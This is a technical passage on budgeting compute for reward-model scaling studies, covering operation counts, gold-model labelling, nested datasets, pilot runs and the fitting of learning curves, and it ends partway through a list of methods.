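Testing a reward model with best-of-N can take more compute than training it. A scaling study also needs labels, generated responses, training runs, a search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and repeats with different seeds. Human labels take working hours, while everything else takes compute, which we can estimate by counting arithmetic operations.

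### Counting operations

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token: 2 to compute the output and 4 to work out how each weight should change. Scoring takes only the first 2. Consider a reward model with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons, each with two responses of 500 tokens. If we ignore the prompts, the dataset has 10^8 tokens, so one pass takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations.

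Now suppose that the team tests this model on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, as Aouad and colleagues did. That is 1.05 million responses, or 5.2 × 10^8 tokens, and scoring them takes

2 × (7 × 10^9) × (5.2 × 10^8) = 7.3 × 10^18 operations.

The test takes 1.75 times as much compute as the training. Model size doesn't affect this ratio, because the compute for each is proportional to model size. Training on one comparison takes as much compute as scoring six responses, so scoring this pool takes more compute than training on any dataset of fewer than about 175,000 comparisons. For a grid cell with 600 comparisons, scoring the pool takes almost 300 times as much compute as training.

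The policy and the gold reward model add their own costs. Here they are for a policy with 4 billion parameters and a gold model with 70 billion:

| Item | Operations | How often the team pays |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the training responses | 0.8 × 10^18 | Once |
| Label them with the gold model | 14 × 10^18 | Once |
| Train the reward model | 4.2 × 10^18 | For every run, including repeats and trial settings |
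| Generate the test pool | 4.2 × 10^18 | Once |
| Score the pool with the gold model | 73 × 10^18 | Once |
| Score the pool with the reward model | 7.3 × 10^18 | For every reward model tested |

Scoring the test pool with the gold model is the largest item, at about 17 times the cost of a training run, but all the reward models can share those scores. Once a study tests more than ten reward models of this size, scoring the pool with them costs more in total than scoring it with the gold model.

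Generation takes longer than operation counts suggest, because a policy writes one token at a time and leaves much of the GPU idle. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both reward models, which took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. If the answers averaged 200 tokens, this was roughly 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or 1.7 × 10^13 per second on each GPU, about 5% of an A100's peak speed.

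Hyperparameter search can take little compute if the team limits it to a few short runs. After some preliminary sweeps, Aouad and colleagues compared two learning rates in pilot runs of 75,000 comparisons and chose the one with the lower loss on 512 validation comparisons. Two such pilots use half as much compute as one run on their full 300,000 comparisons.

Repeated runs are easy to leave out of a study's compute total. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (Richman, 2026), a study of models that predict insurance claims, averages predictions over five seeds and counts the compute for all five. A reward model study that reports a five-seed average but counts the compute for only one run understates its training compute by a factor of five.

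### Gold labels in place of human ones

Nakano and colleagues reported ten minutes per comparison. At that rate, one person working full time would need about eight years to label 100,000 comparisons. The 70-billion-parameter gold model would label them in about 230 GPU-hours, even at the slow speed calculated above.

The team had already used a model instead of people in its own scaling experiments, because human evaluations were noisy and expensive. It trained a separate "validation" reward model with 175 billion parameters on a different part of the human comparisons. This model's scores predicted human preferences well for best-of-N up to N = 64. The team expected the scores to be too high for much larger N, because selection would eventually favour responses that both reward models overrate. The scores were also less reliable for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

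Gao and colleagues went further and defined quality as the gold model's score, so an error that the gold and proxy models share doesn't count as an error. The measured gain can then be larger than the gain people would notice.

Gold labels are also less noisy than human ones. When Gao and colleagues instead drew each label at random from the gold model's preference probabilities, their results were noisier. Clean labels give smoother curves from fewer runs, but they overstate how much information a human comparison provides. By the earlier rule of thumb, a label with a 25% chance of being wrong carries a quarter of the information of a clean one, so a gain measured with 20,000 clean labels might take 80,000 human labels with that error rate.

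Adding noise to gold labels costs nothing. Random flips like those of Coste and colleagues mislabel obvious choices too often, since people rarely get those wrong. Drawing labels from the gold model's probabilities is more realistic because it puts most of the errors on close pairs. A team can run most of its grid with clean labels and repeat a few cells with noisy ones to see how far the curve moves.

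### One dataset for every size

Researchers can draw every dataset size in a study from one large dataset. They put its comparisons in a fixed order and use the first 5,000, then the first 10,000, and so on. Aouad and colleagues nested their ten sizes this way and needed 300,000 comparisons in total, whereas separate datasets would have needed about 560,000.

Nested datasets also make the gap between two sizes easier to measure. Suppose that sampling error behaves like the error of an average, with variance s²/M for M comparisons. With separate datasets, the gap between M/2 and M comparisons has variance

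2s²/M + s²/M = 3s²/M.

With nested datasets, part of the error cancels and the variance is only s²/M.

As with the curves of Aouad and colleagues, the disadvantage is that an unusual early group of prompts affects every later point. Shuffling the dataset and training again reveals some of this effect, but not at the largest size, where every shuffle contains the same comparisons.

Nesting also works poorly with active selection, such as the method of Zhao and Jun, because the pairs may suit only the model used to choose them. A team comparing several reward models on the same data should choose the pairs in advance.

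### Checkpoints in place of separate runs

Checkpoints from a single pass through the largest dataset can replace separate runs on smaller ones, as Bai and colleagues showed. If each dataset is twice the size of the last, this cuts training compute almost in half. But each checkpoint still has to score the test pool. With the ten dataset sizes and the test pool of Aouad and colleagues, checkpoints would reduce the total compute for training the proxies and scoring the pool with them by only about 11%.

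The learning-rate schedule can make checkpoints misleading. Many training recipes gradually reduce the learning rate to zero, because small final steps let the weights settle and usually lower the loss. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero over 100,000 comparisons, it is still at 75% of its starting value after 25,000, whereas a separate run of that length would have finished at zero. The checkpoint has also taken larger steps, with an average learning rate of 88% of the starting value instead of 50%.

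Only the last checkpoint has been trained with the small steps at the end of the learning-rate schedule. Earlier checkpoints will usually look worse than finished runs on the same data, so the curve will exaggerate the benefit of the last doubling of data.

A constant learning rate, which Aouad and colleagues used, treats every dataset size alike, but none of the points shows what a run with a gradually decreasing rate would achieve. A compromise is to train at a constant rate, start a branch at 90% of each dataset size on the grid, and reduce the rate to zero over the last 10% of the comparisons. If the sizes double each time, the branches add only about 10% to the compute used by the longest run.

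Averaging the weights over recent updates is another way to smooth out the last steps. Nakano and colleagues kept a running average in which each new update counted for 1%. This works poorly for very short runs, because after ten updates the average is still about 90% starting weights unless the team corrects for it.

### One pool of responses for every N

The subset estimator described earlier lets every value of N and every reward model in the study share one pool of responses. For N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192, this takes half as many responses as drawing even one fresh set of N responses for each N. However, an unrepresentative set of prompts shifts the whole curve for every reward model.

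The team still has to choose between more prompts and more responses per prompt. Tang and colleagues study this choice for estimating the average score of a fixed policy. If every response costs the same, their error bound is lowest with one response per prompt. If processing a new prompt costs c times as much as generating one more response, the best number of responses per prompt is c^(2/3), or 4 when c = 8.

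Best-of-N needs at least N responses per prompt, so the rule doesn't apply directly. It does suggest generating no more responses per prompt than the largest N of interest and using the rest of the budget for more prompts. A pool of 1,024 prompts with 1,024 responses each takes about as much compute as 128 prompts with 8,192 each, and reduces the error from the choice of prompts by a factor of 2.8. But the curve would stop at 5.9 nats instead of 8.0, so this is a poor choice for a team that expects the gold score to peak later.

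### A linear head on a frozen model

The largest savings come from training only the final scoring layer, or head, and leaving the rest of the language model unchanged. The team runs the language model once on each response and stores the model's final internal state. It can then train every head on the stored states with almost no extra compute, and use them to score the test pool too.

For the 7-billion-parameter example, computing the states takes 1.4 × 10^18 operations for the training data and 7.3 × 10^18 for the test pool. Ten seeds then take about 8.7 × 10^18 operations in total. Training and testing ten complete models would take about 115 × 10^18, or 13 times as many. Pukdee and colleagues used frozen models to test many ways of changing the mix of responses in the training data. They ran ten seeds for each, on safety, mathematics and general instructions.

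A head can only reweight information that the frozen model already represents in a usable form. Once the head's weights are good, more comparisons won't help, while full training could continue to improve the representation. Experiments with a frozen model are therefore likely to underestimate the value of additional comparisons. With very few comparisons, they may overestimate it instead, because a head has far fewer weights to overfit.

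This makes heads better suited to comparing data collection methods than to deciding when to stop collecting. Training the full model in two cells, one small and one large, would show whether the two curves have similar slopes.

### Fewer grid points

Suppose that performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which we call x. The variance of the fitted slope is

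σ² / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where σ² is the variance of a single result and x̄ is the average of x over all runs. If we rescale x to go from 0 to 1, the sum is 1.02 for ten evenly spaced runs. It is 1.00 for just four runs, two at each end. Six of the ten runs therefore add almost nothing to the precision of the slope.

Using four separate runs saves compute because the pool is scored four times instead of ten. Training compute doesn't fall, since two of the runs use the full dataset. With dataset sizes from 600 to 300,000 and a pool of 1.05 million responses, the total compute for training and scoring falls by about 44%.

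However, two dataset sizes can't show whether the trend between them is a straight line. A line from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would hide a threshold like the one Gao and colleagues found near 2,000, because it averages over the flat part below the threshold and the rise above it. The study needs at least one size in between, and a few cheap runs at the lower end can show where learning begins.

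### Larger models or more samples

The same accounting applies to a finished system, which can spend its compute on a larger model or on more samples per prompt. Nakano and colleagues made an early comparison of the two. They varied the size of the policy and reward model together, along with the number of answers sampled, and looked for the combinations with the best validation score for their compute. For their main evaluations they chose three of these:

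| Parameters in each model | Answers sampled | Relative compute per question |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 1 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 68 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 3,700 |

The last column assumes that compute is proportional to parameters times samples. On that basis, the compute used by the 13-billion-parameter system would be enough for best-of-274 with the smallest models, and the compute used by the largest system would be enough for best-of-860 with the 13-billion-parameter ones. The team found that a moderate amount of sampling was usually an efficient use of compute. From each row to the next, the number of answers grows fourfold while model size grows 13- to 17-fold, so most of the extra compute goes to larger models.

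Their other results help explain why sampling was worth including. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest policy to a single answer from it 68% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.75 points in the Bradley-Terry model. Doubling the policy's size raised the validation score by about 0.09 points. Six doublings, which also multiply the compute per answer by 64, would therefore add about 0.54 points. The first few samples probably provide much of the 0.75, so beyond some number of samples, a larger model improves answers more for the same compute.

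These figures leave out the cost of training the larger models. The validation model may also have favoured the largest system, because it probably shared some errors with that system's reward model, which was the same size and from the same family.

### A plan for a small study

Suppose that a team has 10^20 operations and 60 hours of labelling time. It wants to know whether best-of-N improves between 5,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and whether the answer is the same for proxies with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It could proceed as follows:

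1. Generate two responses to each of 80,000 prompts with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and label the pairs with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.
2. Generate a test pool of 1,024 responses to each of 512 other prompts, and score it with the gold model.
3. Compare two learning rates for each proxy size in pilot runs of 20,000 comparisons.
4. Train three seeds of each size at a constant learning rate, each with the comparisons in a different order, and save checkpoints at 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000.
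5. Score the test pool with all 18 checkpoints.

With responses of 500 tokens, the costs are:

| Item | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generating all responses | 2.7 × 10^18 | 3% |
| Gold labels and gold scores | 47.9 × 10^18 | 60% |
| Learning-rate pilots | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1% |
| Training | 6.6 × 10^18 | 8% |
| Scoring with the proxies | 21.7 × 10^18 | 27% |
| Total | 80 × 10^18 | |

About 20 × 10^18 operations remain. Repeating the three small-proxy runs and one large-proxy run with noisy labels would use 12 × 10^18 of them, and the team should keep the rest for failed runs. At the speed implied by Coste and colleagues' figures, the full budget is about 1,700 GPU-hours. The actual time could be several times less, because most of the work here is scoring.

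This study could detect a fairly small improvement. If the gain in gold score is 1 standard deviation at 5,000 comparisons and grows in proportion to √log M, it would be 1.08 at 20,000 and 1.15 at 80,000. If the difference between two proxies' picks has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the error from using 512 prompts is about 0.02. The rise of 0.15 from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons would be easy to see unless the three seeds varied widely, and the rise of 0.07 from 20,000 to 80,000 would probably be visible too.

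The team couldn't identify the shape of the curve. If curves in √log M and log M both fit the results at the two ends, their predictions for 20,000 comparisons differ by only about 0.003, so telling them apart would take well over a hundred times as many prompts. With only two proxy sizes, the team could tell whether the larger one does better but couldn't fit a scaling law for model size.

The team can use the 60 hours of labelling to test whether people notice the improvement. At ten minutes each, that is enough time for 360 comparisons between responses picked by the checkpoints trained on 5,000 and 80,000 comparisons. The standard error of the win rate would be 2.6 points, so a win rate above about 55% for the 80,000-comparison checkpoint would be good evidence that people prefer its picks. The team still wouldn't know how many human comparisons it would need for the same improvement,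 because the gold model produced all the training labels.

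## When small pilot runs predict larger runs

The plan above chooses a learning rate in pilot runs of 20,000 comparisons and then uses it for runs of 80,000. That works only if the rate that wins in the short run also wins in the long one. Pilot runs have three main uses, listed here from least to most demanding:

| Use | Example | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking options | Which of two datasets gives the better reward model? | The options keep the same order at the larger scale |
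| Transferring a setting | Which learning rate suits a 70-billion-parameter model? | The best value stays put or shifts by a known rule |
| Forecasting a value | What accuracy will that model reach? | A formula fitted to small runs holds, with the same constants, all the way to the target |

Suppose a small reward model reaches 64% accuracy with dataset A and 66% with dataset B, and a large one reaches 74% and 75%. The pilot ranks the datasets correctly, although its accuracies are 9 to 10 points lower than the large model's and the gap between them is twice as large. Accurate forecasts can still rank the datasets incorrectly. Forecasts of 74.6% for A and 74.4% for B would each miss by only 0.6 points, but they would wrongly favour A.

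### Ranking datasets

The largest test of ranking comes from pretraining, the initial training of a language model on general text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. The ranking from the 150-million-parameter models was correct for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and those models used about 2% of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter runs.

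The team also tried fitting a scaling law for each dataset and ranking the datasets by the accuracy those laws predicted. None of the eight versions of this method led to better decisions than comparing models of one small size with the same compute.

The mistakes may matter less than a 20% error rate implies. *Signal and Noise* (2025) hypothesizes that rankings are more likely to flip when scores are close or the evaluation is noisy. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal datasets does little harm. Some of these pairs are hard to rank even at full size, because scores from repeated 1-billion-parameter runs on the same data could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

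The pilot's training settings can also reverse a ranking. In their study of data curation, Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public web dataset and on a version of it with duplicates removed more strictly. The original gave better results at one learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the order.

They explain the reversal with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in validation loss is roughly

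−η·a + (η²/2)·c,

where a measures how well the training data pushes the weights in the direction that helps on the validation data, and c measures how much the curvature of the loss makes the step overshoot. Take an invented dataset X with a = 1.0 and c = 8, and a dataset Y with a = 0.8 and c = 2. At η = 0.01, X lowers the loss by 0.0096 and Y by 0.0079. At η = 0.1, X lowers it by 0.06 and Y by 0.07, so the order reverses.

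Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a very small learning rate for pilots, so that *a* determines the ranking. The rank correlation between the pilots and 1-billion-parameter models across 23 datasets rose above 0.95 when the pilots' learning rate was at least 30 times smaller than usual. They tuned the larger models' settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would. The pilots are poor models, but that doesn't matter if the team only wants to rank the datasets.

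Some direct evidence comes from reward models. Shen and colleagues found that UltraFeedback was the best of their four datasets for chat at both 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues got a higher average score from combining two preference datasets than from using either alone, whichever base model they started from. But the benefit Shen's team got from selecting dissimilar pairs mostly disappeared above 350 million parameters. A pilot may therefore be a reasonable guide to large differences between datasets but a poor guide to small gains from filtering a single dataset.

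### Carrying over a learning rate

Reward model teams don't agree on how the learning rate should change with model size. During development, Liu and colleagues used a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ for models with 8 billion parameters and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for all other sizes. In the final runs, with batches 40 times larger, they used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for every size. A pilot with a different batch size from the final run may therefore give the wrong learning rate, even if the best rate doesn't depend on model size.

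The most encouraging result comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate example responses. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers two model families from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additional matrices. The best learning rate was about 10⁻³ at every size, and using that rate everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case separately. The best rate for training all the weights was roughly 30 times lower, so a team can't reuse a rate from LoRA pilots for full training. Like reward models, these models started from pretrained networks, but they were trained with a different loss.

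Good settings are harder to carry over to a longer run than to a larger model. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) shows that, in pretraining, the best settings for a short run must be adjusted for a longer one. This could be a problem for the plan above and for Aouad and colleagues, who also chose their learning rate in shorter runs. Repeating the comparison of rates at full length with the smallest model would check for this and takes little compute. If the same rate is best, training length probably isn't a problem.

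### A scaling law hidden by poor tuning

Forecasts need more than a correct order, and many researchers had concluded that language models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were too erratic to supply them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the real obstacle is poor tuning. They pretrained models with 4 to 34 million parameters to fit a scaling law, used models with 67 and 134 million to validate it, and tested it at 268 million. At each size, they drew configurations of hyperparameters at random and kept the best results. Whether a law appeared depended on how many configurations they tried:

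| Configurations per size | Fitted scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but weak at extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate |

Other choices had less effect on whether the law appeared. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the test predictions by 98%, but the law was recognisable without this change.

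Small models need this much searching because few configurations work well for them. Only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries four random configurations therefore has about a 28% chance of finding at least one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The small model will usually look worse than it could, and a curve fitted to the results will exaggerate the benefit of size.

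Larger models also have fewer hyperparameters that matter. If M is the number of configurations tried and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, the expected error from incomplete tuning shrinks as M^(−2/γ). With γ = 4, trying four times as many configurations halves the error. With γ = 1, the team's estimate for its larger models, it cuts the error by a factor of 16.

The search takes little compute because these models are so small. If the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 configurations at 4 million parameters, the smallest size, takes only 0.4% of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run, compared with 25% at 34 million.

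Even a well-tuned scaling law is unreliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs at four sizes. The laws agreed near the measured sizes but diverged farther out, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss, which almost entirely determines a long extrapolation, varied widely.

This uncertainty was enough to reverse a forecast. The team compared placing normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range, before each block of computation ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). Pre-norm gave better results over the measured sizes. When the team fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the extrapolated curves crossed, and post-norm became better at larger sizes. Pre-norm remained better in the extrapolation when both designs shared one irreducible loss. The team favoured pre-norm because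 it did better at sizes near those measured and was easier to tune.

### What reward models would need

These results come from networks that start with random weights. A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so a team training one can't assume that it needs 256 configurations, or that trying that many will reveal a scaling law. The findings would carry over to reward models only under several conditions.

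For Lourie's result to carry over to reward models, their sensitivity to tuning would have to change with size much as it does in language models. If fine-tuning is not very sensitive to tuning choices at any size, as the LoRA result suggests, a few configurations may be enough, and small reward models are easier to use for pilot runs than Lourie's language models. If small reward models are as sensitive as small language models, a grid with one learning rate per size will give misleading slopes.

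The pretrained networks would also have to be smaller and larger versions of the same model. Lourie and colleagues controlled the data and training of every model, whereas a reward model team usually downloads whatever sizes a developer has released. Few releases are suitable. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* used Qwen3 because newer Qwen releases didn't offer the same range of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

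Data is another difference, because Lourie's team increased the amount of text along with model size, while a team with 50,000 human comparisons usually has to use the same 50,000 at every size. The prediction also depends on there being no abrupt change between the pilot and the target, such as the one Bai and colleagues found on summaries.

Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to choices about the model, with the training data held fixed. Two language models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they have the same pretraining loss, so a researcher can compare designs by loss alone. This no longer holds when the data changes. Their experiments therefore don't support using the method for most decisions about preference data, such as whether to buy more comparisons or switch to another source.

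### The case against easy transfer

A lower loss doesn't always lead to better results on a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 language model tasks from an earlier scaling study. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to predict.

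The choice of validation text could reverse a comparison between two pretraining datasets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one dataset seemed to give better results at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on web text, and the other did when they measured it on computer code. Details of the test also mattered, as results on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a smooth curve in another's.

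The 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and models, so it isn't a general success rate for pilots. Some irregular tasks might look regular with a different metric or a wider range of models. For example, one group's models showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because their losses were too similar. A trend emerged in models that covered a wider range. The three authors say better methods may overcome some of the problems.

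For a reward model, loss on held-out comparisons from the training source corresponds to pretraining loss, and outside benchmarks correspond to the tasks. In *WorldPM*, the same training runs improved on some test sets and not on others, which suggests that reward models have a similar problem, and that a forecast for one test set is little help in predicting results on another.

König and colleagues explain why more pilot runs can't settle whether an effect will carry over to a larger model. They treat a training decision as an experiment in which the treatment is a change such as adding a dataset. Enough small runs can show that the dataset improves small models, but no number of them can establish external validity, which means that the effect is the same for the model the developer cares about. That depends on the results of larger runs that nobody has done.

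Past successes are some evidence that small pilots can predict larger runs. König and colleagues cite a successful forecast for a 67-billion-parameter language model, made from pilots that used a thousandth of the compute. But they also cite scaling laws that held only while the mix of training data stayed the same, and they note that most successful forecasts are of pretraining loss, which is known to change smoothly. Pilots can't reveal an ability that appears only in models larger than those tested.

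Checking a pilot run's prediction at full size takes much less compute for reward models than for pretraining. Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model once on the 100,000 comparisons from the earlier example takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One 1-billion-parameter run in *DataDecide* used 100 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 14 times as much. A reward model team can therefore often train its two best options at full size. Checking a forecast about the effect of additional comparisons costs more, because the team has to buy them first.

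### Predicting from the base model's test scores

A team choosing a base model can avoid training models of several sizes by learning from existing reward models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters into reward models by training each on the same small preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference. They tried ten learning rates and measured accuracy on RewardBench. The best base models beat the Llama 3 model in their size group by 3% to 14%.

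The team then looked for signs of a good base model in results that developers already publish. Several of the 33 benchmarks they examined had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the RewardBench score. The correlation was strongest for ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. But even when the correlation across 40 models was high, the top five models on a benchmark often included few of the top five reward models.

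Combining benchmarks worked better than using one. An elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks weights and sets many of them to zero, kept five predictors: two coding tests, a test of recognising toxic language, a test of following instructions, and the number of parameters. Averaged over the top 5 to top 10, the models it ranked highest overlapped with the actual best reward models 18% more than those ranked highest by the best single benchmark. Its predicted scores had a mean error of 3.2%, which fell to 1.7% after adding estimates of what text each base model was pretrained on.

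These figures are probably optimistic for a new model. The team fitted the final regression to all 40 models and measured the overlap on the same 40. Many of the models also belong to the same families, and scores are easier to predict for a new member of a known family than for a model from an unfamiliar one. The largest model had 10 billion parameters, so the regression provides no evidence about models with 70 billion.

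The small training set is another limit. In the *WorldPM* runs without forum training, the larger model's advantage grew with the amount of fine-tuning data, so the best base model for a small dataset may not be the best for a large one. The regression also can't estimate the effect of adding comparisons, because every model was trained on the same set.

König and colleagues warn that studies of public models are confounded. Newer models tend to have better architectures and more training data that resembles the benchmarks, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. This matters less for choosing a base model than for explaining why it is good. The regression can identify promising models even if coding ability doesn't itself improve reward models, but it isn't enough reason to train a base model on more code.

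A shortlist from such a regression is best used to avoid training 40 reward models, which took Ahrabian's team about 4,500 GPU-hours. If the reward model is for reinforcement learning, the shortlist should favour models related to the policy, since Malik's most accurate reward models were built from a different model than the policy and worked poorly for training it.

### A better measurement of the small model

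A small model sometimes contains useful information that its accuracy doesn't show. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small models' benchmark accuracy is often noisy or at chance, while their loss on general text correlates poorly with later performance. For example, *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems drifted downwards as it trained on more text, although larger models improved steadily on the same data.

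Their alternative, rBridge, doesn't ask the small model to solve the problem. It works in three steps:

1. A much stronger model writes out its reasoning for each problem.
2. The small model reads this reasoning, and the researchers record the negative log-probability it assigns to each token.
3. They average these values, giving more weight to tokens of which the strong model was confident.

The weights are meant to emphasise the steps of the argument over formatting and phrasing. A small model that can't solve a problem may still assign a higher or lower probability to a correct solution, and this probability changes smoothly during training.

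Koh and colleagues tested the metric on the 25 *DataDecide* datasets. With pilots of under 100 million parameters, it correctly ranked 80.8% of dataset pairs for a target model with 1.2 billion parameters. Other metrics needed at least 100 times as much compute to match this accuracy. The comparison used only two benchmarks, on science and common sense, because the harder mathematics tests were too noisy even at the target size.

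A second experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters on six reasoning and coding benchmarks. The average error was about 1.3 to 1.5 points, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers paired checkpoints that had seen the same amount of text. Small and large models both improve with training, so any measure that changes steadily during training would correlate with the larger model's accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the relationship on one pretraining dataset and applied it to another. The error was also low at 7 billion parameters, but the cost of training limited them to one additional dataset.

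For reward models, the natural equivalent is test loss instead of accuracy, but it may help less than rBridge does. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for five of their ten tasks, the best metric in small models was the raw probability of the correct answer, and metrics that compared it with the probability of wrong answers did worse. A reward model's loss also relies on a comparison, always between the preferred response and the rejected one.

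### Signs that a pilot is too small

A pilot that scores 52% on 1,000 two-way comparisons may have learned nothing, because guessing gives 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points. On most of RewardBench 2, guessing gives 25%, because the reward model has to find the one correct response among four.

A pilot with low accuracy can still be useful. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes two tasks on which small language models scored no better than guessing, yet their test losses after training on different datasets correlated highly with those of large models. A team should therefore check test loss before abandoning a pilot. If the differences in loss between datasets are no larger than the variation between seeds, the pilot can't rank the datasets.

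A pilot with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the threshold Gao and colleagues found, would make all datasets look equally bad. To check for this, a team can double the comparisons in the pilot and see whether the test loss falls clearly below 0.69.

*The small model may be unable to judge the task.* The smallest *WorldPM* model learned nothing about correctness, and the smallest reward models for mathematics barely improved on university-level problems, although larger models learned from the same data. An average over many tasks can hide such failures, so the team should examine each domain separately and test whether the starting model can solve any of the problems itself. The starting model's family matters as well as its size. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters judged mathematics better than those built on Llama models with 70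 billion.

If the ranking of two datasets changes with the seed, with a slightly different learning rate, or between pilot runs at 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the team has no reason to trust that ranking at 70 billion. The team can then treat the datasets as tied and choose the cheaper one, or train a full-size model on each.

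## Fitting a learning curve and extrapolating it

To extend a learning curve beyond the measured runs, a team fits a formula to those runs and calculates its value at a larger size. Different formulas, or different constants in the same formula, often fit the runs about equally well but give different values at the larger size.

### Choosing a form

Most learning curves in reward modelling take one of three forms. Here M is the number of comparisons, y is accuracy or gold score, L is test loss, and the other letters are constants to fit.

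| Form | Formula | As M grows |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | y = a + b·log M | Every doubling adds the same amount, without limit |
| Square root of the logarithm | y = a + b·√log M | Each doubling adds slightly less, without limit |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + B·M^(−c) | The loss levels off at E |

The early accuracy studies used the logarithm, and Aouad and colleagues derived the square root from their theorem. Subtracting a power law from a ceiling also describes an accuracy or a gold score that rises towards that ceiling. When the exponent c is close to zero, a power law is almost a straight line in log M, so it can't be distinguished from a logarithm over a short range of dataset sizes.

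Accuracy can't rise linearly with log M forever, but a straight line can fit well over a wide range of M. Suppose that a reward model reaches 66% with 8,000 comparisons and 70% with 64,000, and that noisy test labels limit accuracy to 83%, as they may have done for Stiennon's data. A straight line through the two points rises by 1.33 points per doubling. A power law that levels off at 83% can pass through the same two points and stay within about 0.13 points of the line between them. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 5,500 test pairs is 0.6 points, so no ordinary test set would show the difference. At 64 million comparisons, the power law gives 77.7%, while the line gives 83.3%, which is above the ceiling.

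*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the power law as the middle part of a longer curve. With very little data, the error stays near that of the best guess, and with a great deal it flattens out at the floor. Gao and colleagues' runs with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were on the first plateau. A team should leave such runs out of the fit, because a single exponent can't describe both the plateau and the decline, and should report the omission.

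### Measuring the misfit and searching for the best curve

The usual fitting procedure comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of language models (2022). In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) describe the procedure in detail and test how reliable its results are.

The procedure fits the curve with the Huber loss, which gives one bad run less influence than squared error would. Each run's residual z is the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss, so a residual of 0.01 is an error of about 1%, whether the loss is large or small. The Huber loss is z²/2 when |z| is at most a threshold δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) beyond it. With the usual δ of 0.001, an error of 1% counts 19 times as much as an error of 0.1%, compared with 100 times as much under squared error.

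That threshold suits language model losses measured on very large test sets. For a reward model with a test loss of 0.56, measured on a few thousand pairs, the sampling error alone can be about 1%. Nearly every residual is then beyond the threshold, so the fit minimises the average absolute error. This is acceptable, but a team that wants squared errors to apply to ordinary noise has to choose a larger δ.

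Least squares gives the best a and b directly for the two logarithmic forms, but a power law has to be fitted by iterative search. Its fitting error can have several local minima, and an optimizer that always moves downhill stops at the first one it reaches. The Chinchilla procedure therefore runs the optimizer from a grid of 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. This doesn't show whether a better fit exists, or whether a very different curve fits almost as well.

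### Many curves for the same runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for those other curves in four published sets of pretraining runs, from Apple, DeepMind, Meta and Marin, an open research project. Each set has between 81 and 149 runs. They treated each one as follows:

1. They fitted the five-constant law for model size and data by the standard procedure, from 3,125 starting points.
2. They searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well.
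3. Among these, they found the curves with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest training compute in the set.
4. They compared the compute that the two curves require to reach the same loss.

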